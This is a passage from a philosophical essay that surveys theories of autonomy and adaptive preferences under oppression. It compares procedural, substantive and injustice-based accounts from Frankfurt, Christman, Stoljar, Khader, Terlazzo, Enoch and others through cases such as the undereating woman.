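So reflective endorsement is not sufficient for autonomy. Enoch argues that the same reasoning counts against every account that grounds autonomy entirely in something internal to the person. He includes Christman's account because it considers a person's history only through her own reaction to it.

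The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which an example supports. Suppose the wife is trained in stages. At first she obeys resentfully, then she obeys but feels guilty about her resentment, and in the end she obeys gladly. Her desires are most harmonious at the last stage, so Frankfurt would have to say that she becomes most autonomous when her training is complete. But it is hard to believe that more thorough indoctrination could restore the autonomy that partial indoctrination took away.

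But a good upbringing can go through the same stages. A child may at first tell the truth resentfully, then feel guilty about wanting to lie, and eventually be honest without effort. Few people would say her honesty isn't her own, even though her parents produced both the habit and the conscience that approves of it. The difference has to be that one upbringing was oppressive and the other wasn't, and we can't tell that from the structure of either person's desires. Anyone who accepts the third premise therefore needs a moral judgement about the upbringing or about what it taught. Natalie Stoljar takes the second approach, arguing that a person can't value just anything and still be autonomous.

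### Denying the case or accepting the result

A defender of reflective endorsement can deny that the wife in Friedman's example meets the test. Her upbringing may have taught her not to ask questions, and Christman's conditions exclude approval that depends on such an inhibition. Other procedural theorists demand more skill. In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) draws on Diana Meyers and others to list skills of autonomy, which include imagining oneself in different social roles and taking felt dissatisfaction seriously. The wife is bad at taking her dissatisfaction seriously, because she treats her dislike of housework as a fault to correct. So a procedural theorist can find something wrong with her without condemning obedience.

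This reply probably covers many real cases. It doesn't cover a wife who has no dissatisfaction to attend to, or one who has read the feminist critics, imagined other lives in some detail and stayed where she was. A theorist who insists that nobody could approve of obedience after good enough reflection is judging the reflection by its result, so the test is no longer neutral about content.

Andrea Westlund proposes that an autonomous person must be ready to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. A wife who can only report what her husband thinks fails this test, while one who gives her own defense of obedience may pass. Westlund believes this requirement protects her account from cases of deep oppression. Enoch doubts that it does, and he seems to have good reason, since a deeply oppressed wife could pass if she were articulate enough in defending her obedience.

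Frankfurt's defenders could also accept the result, using a reply that Enoch supplies but finds depressing. On this reply, if nothing in the woman objects to going hungry, there is no self for her oppressors to override, so her choice is as autonomous as anyone's, though her situation may still be bad and unjust. Enoch thinks this would be oppression's absolute victory, and that philosophers should accept it only if they can find no alternative.

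Christman accepts something close to it. Enoch cites Christman's *Relational Autonomy, Liberal Individualism, and the Social Constitution of Selves* (2004) for the explicit claim that oppression is consistent with autonomy. Christman's reasons are partly political. Khader reports his argument that ignoring the values of women and other marginalized people may be inconsistent with the aims of feminism. Christman also refuses to class traditional ways of life as non-autonomous by definition. A review of his 2009 book, *The Politics of Persons*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the kind of theory he opposes with a military code of honour that demands unconditional obedience. On such a theory, a soldier who lives by the code is not autonomous, however long and critically he has reflected on it.

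Christman's position seems more plausible in the soldier's case than in the wife's. Both have promised to obey, but people who feel sure that the wife isn't autonomous often feel less sure about the soldier. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the soldier may have had other careers open to him and his society may have honoured his choice. If that explains the different reactions, the problem in the wife's case lies in her circumstances, and Christman's critics can say so without claiming that obedience is incompatible with autonomy.

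Intuitions do not settle the matter either. Khader observes that feminist philosophers disagree about whether a wife who reflectively endorses submission is autonomous. Meyers, Christman, Friedman and Khader herself think that traditional lives can be autonomous, while Stoljar, Westlund and Catriona Mackenzie think that any theory that implies this is wrong. Christman's position shows that a philosopher can consistently call the wife autonomous and her marriage unjust, but it leaves open whether anyone should defer to a preference just because it is autonomous.

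### Khader's case against procedural accounts

Since Khader thinks the wife may well be autonomous, she attacks procedural accounts on different grounds. In her 2009 article, she argues that they misidentify adaptive preferences, by which she means only the suspect ones, and that they guide public institutions badly. According to Ann Cudd's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader goes on in her 2011 book to reject three procedural theories of autonomy as either intuitively implausible, unsuited to development practice or morally objectionable.

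Khader argues from cases in gender and development work, but the undereating woman is enough to show how such objections apply to Frankfurt, Christman and Bruckner. Suppose she still feels hungry, wants more food and is ashamed of wanting it. On Frankfurt's test, she disowns her desire for food. An official who discounted disowned desires would wrongly ignore her hunger and respect her self-denial. If she loses both the shame and the hunger, she has no disowned desire for the official to discount.

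Christman's original test also picks out harmless preferences. A strict aunt might have forced the woman's cousin to eat proper meals as a girl, when the girl resisted and would have resisted more if she had thought about it. The cousin now eats well and enjoys it. Her preference fails the test, but no nutrition programme has any reason to question it. The later version, which tests only for alienation, handles her case better. But to apply either version, an official would have to learn a lot about someone's childhood and predict how she would react to an accurate account of it, which a clinic can't do for everyone who declines a meal.

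Officials could apply Bruckner's criterion more easily, since they could ask the woman to think about her preference and say whether she approves of it. If she does, however, they have learned nothing about the malnutrition that made them ask. Bruckner could fairly reply that he was describing what it is rational for a person to pursue, not offering a way to find people who need help. Khader's practical complaint therefore shows only that his criterion would be a poor tool for finding them.

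Khader's moral objection is that calling deprived people non-autonomous treats a problem that deprivation imposed on them as a problem with their attitudes. Officials who accept this diagnosis may offer a woman lessons in critical reflection when her household needs to share its food more fairly. Cudd replies that the opposite diagnosis has a drawback too. If people's autonomy is intact, they have no autonomy skills to improve, so they can't change their communities that way and seem to need outside help all the more.

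Cudd's main objection is that Khader draws a metaphysical conclusion from moral and pragmatic premises. The woman's preference might not be her own even if it would be wrong or useless to tell her so. Cudd admits that she is simplifying, but the argument does have this gap. Khader suggests an answer in her 2020 article. She argues that autonomy is partly a philosophers' term of art, with purposes such as limiting paternalism. Where intuitions conflict, feminists may choose the conception of autonomy that serves those purposes without making oppression worse.

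This is a reasonable way to choose a concept for public use, but it doesn't refute someone like Enoch, who wants to know whether going hungry is part of a life the woman is authoring, whatever officials do with the answer. So Khader's argument is more convincing as a claim about which preferences institutions should question than about which preferences are autonomous.

### Whether the test needs a theory of the good

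Khader concludes that identifying adaptive preferences requires a theory of the good. This is plausible for a nutrition programme, whose staff start from the judgement that malnutrition is bad for people and use it to decide whom to approach. They don't first establish that a woman who undereats is alienated from her preference, and it isn't clear why they should.

The failure of procedural tests does not by itself establish the conclusion, because a theorist could appeal to justice instead. The trouble with the woman's preference may be that unfair treatment shaped it, or that nobody offered her a decent alternative. Both proposals require moral judgement, but neither obviously requires a full account of what makes a life go well. Khader would need to show that they fail too, or that they rely on an unstated theory of the good. She has a better chance against the second, since a decent alternative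 presumably means one that is good for the woman.

A theory of the good also leaves open what officials may do once they have identified someone as deprived. Suppose two women are equally malnourished because they put themselves last. One wishes she could stop, and the other has thought about it for years and approves. A standard of good nutrition identifies both as malnourished, and both should have enough food within reach. But counselling against self-denial would help the first woman do what she already wants to do, whereas the second would have grounds to resent it. Whether each woman endorses her self-denial therefore still matters to how officials may treat her, even though it played no part in identifying her as malnourished.

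The same standard would apply to a monk who fasts until his health suffers, even though he may have had every other option open to him. A theorist has to consider something besides the harm to distinguish him from the undereating woman. Khader's own definition does this by adding a condition about the circumstances in which the preference formed.

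## Theories of autonomy that set conditions on what a person values

A philosopher who thinks that reflective endorsement fails as a test of autonomy in cases of deep oppression can still argue that the undereating woman's preference isn't fully her own, and add a moral condition to explain why. Perhaps nobody can make a preference for her own subordination truly hers, or perhaps this woman thinks too little of herself to count as running her own life. Such a theory is substantive, but it is still a theory of autonomy, because the supposed defect lies in the woman's relation to her preference and not in the harm that hunger does her.

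### The feminist intuition

Natalie Stoljar made a well-known case for theories of this kind in a 2000 paper. She used the term "feminist intuition" for the idea that preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity aren't autonomous, and argued that procedural theories can't account for it. Her test case was *Taking Chances*, the sociologist Kristin Luker's study of women who had access to contraception but risked unwanted pregnancy, became pregnant, and had abortions. Lee (2022), in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*, describes how Stoljar used the study.

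Luker's subjects knew about contraception and could get it. Luker argued that their decision to take a chance was not irrational, because they had weighed the costs and benefits. Stoljar was interested in what they counted as costs and benefits. Norms that came up in the interviews included the ideas that it is unseemly for a woman to plan for sex, that pregnancy makes her more worthy, and that women normally bargain for marriage by proving their fertility. Stoljar considers these norms oppressive and misguided, and thinks the women internalized them through feminine socialization.

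Stoljar then went through the conditions procedural theorists have proposed, including endorsement, coherence, self-knowledge and freedom from whatever inhibits reflection. On her reading, Luker's subjects meet them all. So if their choices weren't autonomous, those conditions aren't enough for autonomy. She proposed that the women lacked normative competence, a skill that requires true beliefs about norms and the ability to reflect critically on one's decisions. A woman who has internalized the norm that motherhood increases her worth believes something false and can no longer see that it is false.

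The argument has no force against someone who doesn't share the intuition, and many people may not. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion, asked people about a woman who endures domestic violence. They often thought she had adapted to it, and they tended to see her attitude as rational, free and an expression of her identity. This doesn't refute Stoljar, since people may call an attitude free when they mean only that nobody forced it on the woman. Respondents also showed some tendency to blame her. But the survey makes it harder to assume that the intuition is widely shared.

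Luker's interviews may also be a poor test case. Elizabeth Sperry (2013), in *Dupes of Patriarchy*, argues that Stoljar and Anita Superson judge women's autonomy from generalizations, without examining how each woman decided. A woman might risk pregnancy because she knows that men will value her only if she proves her fertility, without believing that fertility makes her worth more. In the 1960s women had strong economic and social reasons to marry, so she would have had to deal with men's values whether or not she shared them. Lee also reports Sperry's example of an interviewee who gave up contraception because the responsibility kept her from enjoying sex, which Sperry sees as a protest against the norms.

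Stoljar's argument requires only that some of Luker's subjects had internalized the norms, and Sperry seems to accept that some had. But nobody can identify those women from their choices, because all the subjects took the same risk.

Lee raises a different problem, using Diana Meyers's example of a macho man who overpowers his wife, sometimes beats her, and respects himself for it. He has internalized a false norm and can't see that it is false, so he lacks normative competence too. Lee finds it implausible that he is no more autonomous than the women his norms harm, since his social position allows him to do much more. Stoljar could accept this result, as Susan Wolf accepts a similar one about the son of a sadistic tyrant, whose upbringing has left him unable to tell right from wrong. Wolf considers him neither free nor morally responsible. But if people lack autonomy because they can't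 see that their norms are false, oppression is only one of the causes, and Stoljar's theory is about moral error in general.

### Ruling out values or requiring self-worth

Superson's theory is strongly substantive in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sense, because it rules out certain preferences directly. She starts from the idea that rational desires are those a person would have if properly informed, and adds a Kantian requirement that the person appreciate her own moral worth. Someone who desires her own oppression fails this requirement. Superson compares her to someone who chooses slavery, and concludes that such "deformed desires" are irrational and not the woman's own.

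As the comparison with slavery suggests, deformed desires of this sort benefit other people at the expense of the person who has them. When the undereating woman prefers less food, her husband and sons eat more than they need. When Hill's Deferential Wife moves to a new city for her husband's career, he gets a better job and she loses her friends. This distinguishes deformed desires from merely unhealthy ones, such as a smoker's. But it can't be the whole defect, because someone who donates a kidney also accepts harm to herself for another person's benefit, and she may do so with a secure sense of her own worth. The defect would have to be that the undereating woman gives her own interests less weight than other people's, which nobody can tell from how much she eats.

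A common objection to strong theories is that they confuse governing oneself with governing oneself correctly. A man who thinks carefully about whether to cheat his business partner, and then does, has made a bad decision, but it seems to be his own. If immoral choices can be autonomous, it isn't obvious why servile ones can't be.

Weaker theories avoid this objection by requiring a certain attitude toward oneself while leaving the person free to value anything. Paul Benson describes a passionate, excitable woman whose husband, a physician, treats her temperament as a sign of mental instability. She trusts him and the medical establishment behind him, so she comes to think she is incompetent. She can still reason well, and she doesn't resist the change because her reasons for accepting it seem good to her. Benson argues that she lacks autonomy because she has lost her sense of being worthy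 to act. He defines this sense as regarding oneself as competent to answer for one's conduct by standards one thinks others might appropriately apply.

The definition explains what has gone wrong with the physician's wife without any judgement of her goals. It works less well for another of Benson's own examples, a successful eighteen-year-old student who spends a lot of time and money on her appearance because she feels bad about not having "the right look". She thinks the fashion industry's standards properly apply to her, and she may feel competent to answer for herself by those standards. If so, she meets Benson's condition, although he had used her kind of case to show that Christman's historical test is too permissive.

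Khader describes an elderly Javanese woman who remembered being told as a child that women must discipline themselves because they are superior to men, who can't discipline themselves. A woman who denies herself food for this reason doesn't lack a sense of her own worth, so if her preference isn't autonomous, a weak substantive theory like Benson's doesn't explain why.

### Stoljar's later account

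Normative competence isn't a strong condition either, although Stoljar originally presented it as one. Benson pointed out that it is a capacity, and people who can recognize a false norm may still choose to live by it. Stoljar accepted the correction in "Autonomy and Adaptive Preference Formation", her chapter in Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), and also changed her view. She still thought that explaining the feminist intuition requires a substantive theory of autonomy, but she no longer thought the theory had to restrict the content of people's preferences.

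Stoljar concedes to Khader that a definition of adaptive preferences should be psychological and shouldn't mention autonomy, and to Bruckner that unconscious adaptation can be harmless. A widow may gradually, without deciding to, stop wanting to share experiences with her late husband and start wanting to share them with someone new, and nobody would call the new preference a failure of autonomy. Stoljar argues only that there is an autonomy deficit in many of the preferences that worry feminists, those in which people adapt to their own oppression. Which condition of autonomy these preferences fail depends on which of Elster's two tests one uses to identify adaptation.

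If adaptation happens without the person's awareness, it violates procedural independence, Dworkin's and Christman's requirement that nothing has distorted the person's reflection. Christman counts a lack of minimal education or of exposure to alternatives as a distortion. Ann Cudd holds that oppressed people's desires often result from indoctrination, manipulation or adaptation to unfair circumstances. If she is right, their desires for what oppresses them will usually fail the condition, although Stoljar says that in principle each case needs its own examination. Khader had argued that the Javanese woman could be perfectly reflective about her values. Stoljar replies that present reflection doesn't settle the matter, which also depends on whether anyone coerced her into those values and whether she ever encountered others.

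Procedural theorists can therefore explain the deficit, but Stoljar thinks they lose their moral neutrality in doing so, because someone has to decide which education is good enough and which alternatives are adequate. She also cites Cudd's argument that no purely empirical account of coercion can separate a forced choice from a hard one. The loss of neutrality may be smaller than it sounds. Christman could require that people be able to read and that they know others live differently. This is a moral standard, but a minimal one that many people who disagree about the role of women could accept, and it would probably not rule out the Javanese woman's preference.

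Elster's other test for adaptation is whether the person was free to do otherwise. Stoljar interprets this freedom morally, as having a range of acceptable options, an idea she takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz imagines a wild beast hunting a woman on a desert island. She makes choices all day, but they are all about how to avoid being eaten, so her life isn't autonomous. On this test, a preference is not fully autonomous if the person formed it only because better options were unavailable.

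Khader objected that a theory like Raz's would count a bullfighter's preference as adaptive because bullfighting is dangerous and therefore inconsistent with flourishing, though intuitively the preference isn't adaptive. Stoljar answers that Raz's condition applies to a person's options and not to what she picks. A bullfighter who could have done many other worthwhile things is autonomous, even if bullfighting is a bad choice. By the same reasoning, which requires no judgement about self-denial, a monk who fasts until his health suffers is autonomous if he could have lived differently, while a woman who undereats because she has no decent alternative isn't.

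Stoljar extends the test to richer countries by saying that autonomy comes in degrees and that oppressed groups have fewer good options than others. She uses Cudd's example of couples in which the wife stays at home because the husband can earn more. Each couple decides sensibly, but together their decisions reinforce the expectation that women do unpaid work, and women's job prospects get worse. Stoljar grants that these decisions are deliberate planning, not adaptation. But if a woman has less autonomy whenever she has fewer good options than comparable men, she is less autonomous in deciding to become an engineer as well as in deciding to stay at home. Only the further requirement that she formed a preference *because* her options were poor can distinguish between her preferences.

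### Bargaining with patriarchy

Some philosophers deny that anything is wrong with preferences of this kind. Uma Narayan discusses the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. The women say openly that this limits their education and movement and makes them dependent on men. They also value the modesty that veiling expresses and the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. They can't have the benefits without the restrictions, so Narayan describes them as bargaining with patriarchy. Harriet Baber makes a similar point about Vasanti, an Indian woman whom Martha Nussbaum describes as staying with an abusive husband. Vasanti prefers being beaten at home to living on the street, but she would leave at once if she had somewhere better to go.

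Stoljar accepts that these women reason well, but denies that this makes them autonomous. Weighing benefits and drawbacks shows that a person is rational, but most theories of autonomy require something more, such as authenticity or adequate options. This seems right, since a man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint also reasons well but does not act autonomously.

Stoljar's other reply to Baber is less convincing. Baber says that Vasanti, like the fox, doesn't really prefer what she chooses. Stoljar infers that both are deceiving themselves about their true preferences, and adds that many theorists consider self-deception incompatible with autonomy. The fox may be deceiving himself when he pretends not to want the grapes. But Vasanti can know, without any pretence, that she would rather live without violence and that nobody is offering her that. In Enoch's terms, her preference hasn't adapted,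 and any deficit lies in the choice she has to make.

Some women keep their preferences even when an alternative becomes available. Stoljar cites a *New York Times Magazine* report on a small American town where a factory closed and many men lost their jobs. In several families the wife became the main earner, yet both spouses still called the husband the head of the household. Elster took reversibility as a mark of adaptation, but this preference for a male head did not reverse when the circumstances that had supported it changed. Stoljar concludes that a stable preference may still lack autonomy, because the way a person acquired it can fail the test of procedural independence.

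### Khader's objection and Cudd's reply

Khader objects to the practical consequences of these theories. If a woman lacks autonomy because she has the wrong values, restoring her autonomy means getting her to give them up. Khader argues in her book that this encourages people simply to abandon their existing systems of value. She also objects, as she does to procedural accounts, that this approach places the fault in people's attitudes.

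She also thinks it makes for ineffective policy. A mother who has her daughter's genitals cut may be trying to make sure that the daughter can marry, and a campaign against the mother's beliefs wouldn't change the daughter's need for a husband. An essay in The Philosopher gives a similar example about girls who leave school early. People who design programmes without asking the girls for their views can miss that the real problem is violence at school, or that marriage offers more economic security than an education.

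In her review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Cudd answers Khader's case against substantive accounts the same way she answers her case against procedural ones. She argues that moral and practical worries can't show that a preference is autonomous. Similarly, a diagnosis can be correct even when every available treatment would do more harm than the disease. Cudd also suspects that Khader is oversensitive to painful but reasonable criticism of cultures.

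Cudd is right about the inference, and the reverse inference fails too. Khader worries that once officials judge people non-autonomous, liberals have no grounds for objecting to coercion. She imagines a policy that refuses health care to poor women until they stop starving themselves for their families. Stoljar answers that the policy would defeat its own purpose, because coercion would further reduce the autonomy it is meant to restore. She adds that liberals don't force Jehovah's Witnesses to change their beliefs about blood transfusions, even if those beliefs come from indoctrination.

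Khader's complaint about where the fault lies applies to Superson, who locates it in what the woman wants. It applies partly to Benson, since the physician's wife has lost her self-worth but her husband caused the loss. It doesn't apply to Stoljar's test of adequate options, which locates the fault in the woman's circumstances and implies that she needs better options, whatever she values.

None of this establishes whether the undereating woman's preference is autonomous. The main direct evidence that it isn't autonomous is still the feminist intuition, which Khader doesn't share. The two sides do disagree about some policies. Stoljar would allow health campaigns and incentives that aim to change what people value, as long as nobody is coerced. She takes Khader to rule these out on the ground that people arrived at their values autonomously. But Khader may have softened her position. Stoljar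 notes that Khader allowed in a 2012 article that adaptive preferences sometimes reveal compromised autonomy, though they need not.

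## Preferences shaped by injustice or by too few options

To apply Stoljar's test of adequate options, we judge what a woman could have had, not what she wants. Two other accounts also require a moral judgement about a person's circumstances. Rosa Terlazzo asks whether the person had good alternatives when she developed her preference, and David Enoch asks whether an injustice to her shaped it. Neither of them rules out any preference as non-autonomous because of its content alone.

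### Live and valuable alternatives

Critics of the concept of adaptive preferences complain that it treats adults like children who don't know what is good for them. In *Adaptive preferences and children's options*, Terlazzo tries to answer this complaint while keeping a concept that people can use against injustice. She calls only suspect preferences adaptive, by which she means those that aren't autonomous. On her account, a preference is autonomous only if the person encountered "both live and valuable" alternatives while developing it.

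A live alternative is roughly one a person could seriously imagine taking up. A village girl who once saw a film about a woman surgeon has heard of an alternative, but she may not be able to seriously imagine becoming a surgeon herself. The alternative also has to be worth having, so a choice between two violent husbands wouldn't count.

Any preference could pass the test on this account, which Terlazzo calls indirectly substantive. Suppose a woman grew up among households that shared food equally, could easily have joined one, thought it over, and still preferred to eat last. Terlazzo would count her preference as autonomous and defer to it fully. Enoch's undereating woman has the same preference, but she fails the test if she never had such an alternative. To make her more autonomous, a government should improve her options, and she may keep her values if she still likes them best. So Khader's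 complaint that theories of autonomy push deprived women to abandon their values has little force against Terlazzo.

Terlazzo's account still needs a theory of value. She has criticized Nussbaum's definition for its perfectionism, but anyone who applies her own test has to decide, for instance, whether a single life without children is a valuable alternative to a traditional marriage. People who disagree about the good life will disagree about that too, though they can do so without telling a woman who wants a traditional marriage that what she wants is worthless.

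Her test also applies to preferences that nobody has reason to criticize. A man from a remote fishing village may love fishing, though he never had another livelihood available. His preference isn't fully autonomous by Terlazzo's standard, although fishing is a fine thing to love and nobody has wronged him. She could reply that his preference merely doesn't warrant *full* deference. But it is hard to see what anyone should do differently about him, except perhaps make sure his children have a choice.

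In *Children, Adults, and Adaptive Preferences*, Terlazzo (2014) thinks philosophers have neglected children in discussing adaptive preferences. The paper compares two women. Simone is wealthy and puts up with a lot of discomfort and expense for beauty practices her society approves of. Elisa is poor, eats only after her husband has had his fill, and often goes hungry. Simone may regard beauty as an art worth suffering for, or may be right that it will help her find a partner. Elisa may think self-sacrifice is the highest good, or may want her husband well fed because his heavy labour supports the family. For adults like them, Terlazzo favours discussion guided by their own convictions.

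Their daughters are in a different position because a young child's views about the good are rarely reasonable yet, and there is no general presumption against paternalism toward children. So other people may try to give the daughters a wider set of attractive options before their preferences form.

Terlazzo admits that if others can respect Elisa's autonomy as she is, it is unclear why they should prevent her daughter from turning out the same way. A school that teaches the daughter to expect an equal share of dinner may also be acting against Elisa's wishes. One possible answer is that a preference can be bad for someone at one time and not at another. *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (Terlazzo 2018) defends that conclusion by appeal to transformative experiences. Elisa's preference may have been bad for her when she acquired it as a girl but still suit her as an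 adult.

### Enoch's case against judging the content

Enoch starts from consent, which lets people make it permissible for others to do things that would otherwise wrong them. He thinks people have this power because an autonomous life is a better life. His distinction between nonalienation (living by one's own commitments) and sovereignty (making one's own decisions) matters here because a person can have one without the other. If others stop a weak-willed man from doing something he himself disapproves of, they may bring his life closer to his commitments, but they take the decision away from him.

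The undereating woman makes the final decision to give away her dinner, so her sovereignty is intact. If her choice lacks autonomy, it must be because she isn't living by commitments that are really hers. Enoch has already rejected the view that harmony among her desires would make them hers. He also has three objections to the obvious alternative, that nobody could autonomously want something so bad and unfair to herself.

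Sometimes people use unjust means to improve what someone wants. Suppose a gang kidnaps a bigot and brainwashes him into tolerance. Nothing is wrong with the content of his new preference, but it isn't fully his own.

Enoch also thinks that for any preference, one can describe circumstances in which a person would hold it autonomously. A woman might go hungry for her husband's sake purely out of love, in a society where nobody else does this or expects it. Enoch doesn't recommend this, but he sees no failure of autonomy in it.

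In his remaining objection, Enoch notes that philosophers place the undereating woman of the original example in a strongly patriarchal society. He doubts that readers would find the example as persuasive without that setting, which suggests that they are responding to the history of her preference.

Pettigrew supports Enoch here with a milder example from Virginia Woolf. In a 1931 essay, Woolf described a phantom called the Angel in the House, a charming woman who took the worst piece of chicken, sat in the draught, and always preferred other people's wishes to her own. Pettigrew imagines a man in a fairly egalitarian society who forms the same preferences after a balanced upbringing and some reflection. People might find him strange, but they would almost admire him and wouldn't question his autonomy.

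These cases count heavily against Superson, who holds that such desires can't be the woman's own. They count much less against Khader, who also judges preferences by their content but doesn't say that harmful ones lack autonomy. She can agree that the loving wife is autonomous and still think the wife needs more food. Enoch's objections therefore apply to content-based theories of autonomy, but not necessarily to substantive definitions of adaptive preference.

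### The injustice criterion

If the history of a preference matters, Enoch has to say which histories undermine autonomy. Causes outside the person shape everyone's preferences, so outside influence alone can't be the problem. Enoch sees problems with listing bad influences such as coercion and manipulation. He doubts that anyone can define these without moral judgement, and it isn't clear that every deeply oppressed person has been coerced or manipulated. He would also want to know what the listed influences have in common.

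He proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if it was shaped "in the appropriate way" by unjust conditions that violate the person's own rights or entitlements. This condition is sufficient for an autonomy deficit, but he accepts that such deficits have other sources, such as false beliefs and inner conflict. He doesn't claim that the woman feels alienated from her preference, and in a deep oppression case she does not.

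In the ordinary fable, nobody wrongs the fox, so his change of heart may be irrational, but it doesn't lack autonomy in this sense. But suppose the fox was entitled to the grapes and could easily have had them until Aesop took them away. Enoch says that if the fox then comes to prefer not having grapes, his preference isn't autonomous.

Both foxes have the same preference, and both have it because they can't get the grapes, so Enoch has to explain what the theft adds. He appeals to being the author of one's own life. On his view, someone who acts on a preference that her oppressors gave her is more their pawn than the author of her life. He admits that he has no analysis of authorship, but is willing to bet that a good one would support him. His answer is more convincing for the woman than for the fox, because the social order that wrongs her also benefits from her not wanting more, whereas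 Aesop didn't need the fox to stop wanting the grapes.

The words "in the appropriate way" exclude some preferences that injustice has caused. Enoch imagines that someone kidnaps him and holds him for years in a room with little but a piano. He grows to like playing and still does after his release. He would never have taken it up without the kidnapping, but his love of the piano seems to be his own. Enoch explains that to meet the condition, a preference has to be sensitive to the injustice *as* an injustice, and here the wrongness of the kidnapping is irrelevant. He concedes that this isn't fully clear, and relies partly on our ability to recognize a deviant causal chain.

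The deficit also comes in degrees. Other things being equal, it is larger when the injustice was more serious and when the injustice did more than other causes to shape the preference. A girl whose parents occasionally gave her brother the bigger portion may have a slight deficit, while a girl who went hungry throughout her childhood may have a large one.

Enoch and Terlazzo disagree about hardship that is nobody's fault. Enoch considers a man who has come to settle for very little because he is poor. On Enoch's view, the man's preference isn't autonomous if his poverty was unjust, but it may have no autonomy deficit if the poverty wasn't unjust and he has no inner conflict about the preference. Terlazzo would still ask whether he had any live and valuable alternatives. Enoch's answer seems right if the question is who wronged the man. Terlazzo has the better case on how far he has chosen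 his own life, because natural causes such as drought can limit a person's choices as much as injustice can.

They also disagree about people who have been wronged but still have plenty of options. Suppose someone lies to Enoch's aspiring composer about her talent, and she comes to prefer philosophy to music. If she had several other good careers open to her, she could pass Terlazzo's test, but her preference is compromised on Enoch's criterion.

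Under a demanding theory of justice, Enoch's account would imply that very few preferences are fully autonomous. He replies that this would be sad but not implausible, and that the fault would lie with politics, not his theory. This is a reasonable reply about autonomy. But if nearly everyone's preferences have some deficit, an official would learn very little from finding one in a particular preference, and would have to rely mostly on the two measures of degree, which Enoch doesn't say how to combine.

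### Making a preference one's own

Enoch thinks that a compromised preference can become more autonomous if the person later autonomously endorses it, even though its history hasn't changed. He therefore doesn't treat freedom from unjust influence as strictly necessary for autonomy.

Enoch tentatively suggests that, for this endorsement, she may have to understand that her preference began with a deficit, understand why, and endorse it with that understanding. He thinks serious reflection may be a fair demand here because there is a known defect to repair, although philosophers often object that tests of autonomy demand too much reflection, since most people never examine their tastes. He adds that the motives behind her endorsement must not have the same kind of deficit.

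One of Pettigrew's examples shows how this could work. In 2012, a lesbian woman in the UK comes to prefer staying unmarried because she can't legally marry a woman. Two years later, she can. She might look back, see that an unjust law put her off marriage, and decide that she likes her life as it is for reasons unrelated to the law. The preference then seems to be her own.

The undereating woman would find this much harder. If she endorses going hungry because she believes that a good wife comes last, and the same upbringing gave her that belief, her endorsement has the same defect as her preference. Enoch's condition on motives therefore stops the problem of deep oppression from returning. But it also leads to a regress like the one hierarchical theories faced, since each endorsement needs sound motives and those motives have a history too. Enoch can stop the regress by finding motives that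 no injustice shaped, but someone who has been oppressed since infancy may have few relevant motives of that kind.

### Consent and interference

For Enoch, the force of a person's consent can depend on what shaped the preference behind it. Suppose the aspiring composer comes to prefer philosophy because she lacks musical talent, and she lets a friend take her instruments. Her consent is valid, and the friend has not stolen them. If she gave up music because someone lied to her about her talent, her consent may not have full force, even if the friend had nothing to do with the lie.

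Enoch distinguishes these cases from choices among bad options, as when the Mormon woman becomes a man's third wife because her alternatives are worse. Her choice may still be autonomous. But she hasn't consented to having only those options, so her consent to the marriage doesn't excuse whoever limited them.

Enoch argues that if injustice has changed a woman's ranking of her options, so that she would turn down a better marriage even if she could have one, the usual autonomy-based reason against interfering becomes weaker and may disappear. He calls this a "dangerous conclusion" and compares the case to helping a friend. People have some reason to help a friend with a slightly foolish project because it is his own, but less reason if he only wants to do it because somebody wronged him.

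The conclusion gives nobody a reason to interfere. It means only that other reasons for interfering, such as preventing serious harm, have less to outweigh. Enoch expects many considerations to hold a government back anyway:

- Interventions are expensive and often fail.
- Officials will find it hard to tell how far injustice shaped a preference.
- A general rule of protecting people's choices may be worth having even if it protects some nonautonomous ones.
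- Communities that disagree about justice sometimes have to leave the disagreement aside in order to live together.

The woman's sovereignty is a separate obstacle. Enoch deferred the question of how much weight to give it, and returned to the subject in *Autonomy as Non-alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022). In the earlier article, he is more confident about prevention. He argues that by the time a woman is deciding whether to starve herself, the state may already have failed her by not giving her an adequate range of options.

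Doctors face a version of the problem when a patient's request rests on unjust social norms. In *First among equals*, Pennings and Symons ask whether the preferences behind such requests have the authority that respect for patients' autonomy usually gives them. They report that some philosophers think they don't, because the preferences reflect the patient's society and not her true self. On that view, a doctor who refuses to act on them doesn't violate her autonomy. Enoch's distinction shows that this doesn't follow, because the doctor may override her sovereignty even if he leaves her nonalienation untouched. Refusing to perform an operation is also much easier to defend than performing one she has refused, since the doctor who won't operate at least leaves her body alone.

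In an essay for the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew has since described a medical case that Enoch's criterion may not cover. A patient agrees to risky surgery after growing up in a society where films, schools and parents all teach that only productive lives are valuable. The patient has also learned that being productive means doing a kind of work that the illness, if untreated, will make impossible. Pettigrew suggests that this consent is not fully effective, and that the surgeon would not act well by relying on it. Enoch can agree if teaching people this wrongs them. But suppose everyone sincerely believes it and nobody has lost anything they were entitled to. Then there is no deficit by Enoch's criterion, and Terlazzo's test explains the case better, because no other idea of a worthwhile life was ever a live option for the patient.

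### An activist who learns to value collective action

Pettigrew doubts that injustice always leaves a deficit, even when it clearly shapes what someone wants. In one example, a gay man in a severely homophobic society values his self-sufficiency and hates depending on others. He faces attacks in the street, police intimidation and insecure work, and realizes he can't fix any of this alone. He grudgingly joins an activist group and chafes at its commitment to collective action. Over time, the shared work becomes a large part of what gives his life meaning. If he could now overturn the homophobia alone or with his allies, he would choose to do it with them.

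His ranking has reversed because the option he used to prefer was unavailable, so his preference is adaptive even in Enoch's strict sense. Oppression directed at him caused the change. Yet Pettigrew hesitates to call his choices nonautonomous, and most people would probably hesitate too.

Enoch can't easily say that the deficit is small. The injustice is grave and it dominated the preference's history, so the deficit should be large on both of his measures.

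Enoch could say that the activist has made the preference his own. The activist knows how he came to value collective action and may still endorse it. If he endorses it only because the movement taught him to prize solidarity, his endorsement has the same history as the preference. But he may have older grounds, such as a sense of fairness he had before he joined. This answer works well for a reflective activist, but less well for one who came to love the work and never thought about why, because Enoch would have to say that the preference isn't fully his yet.

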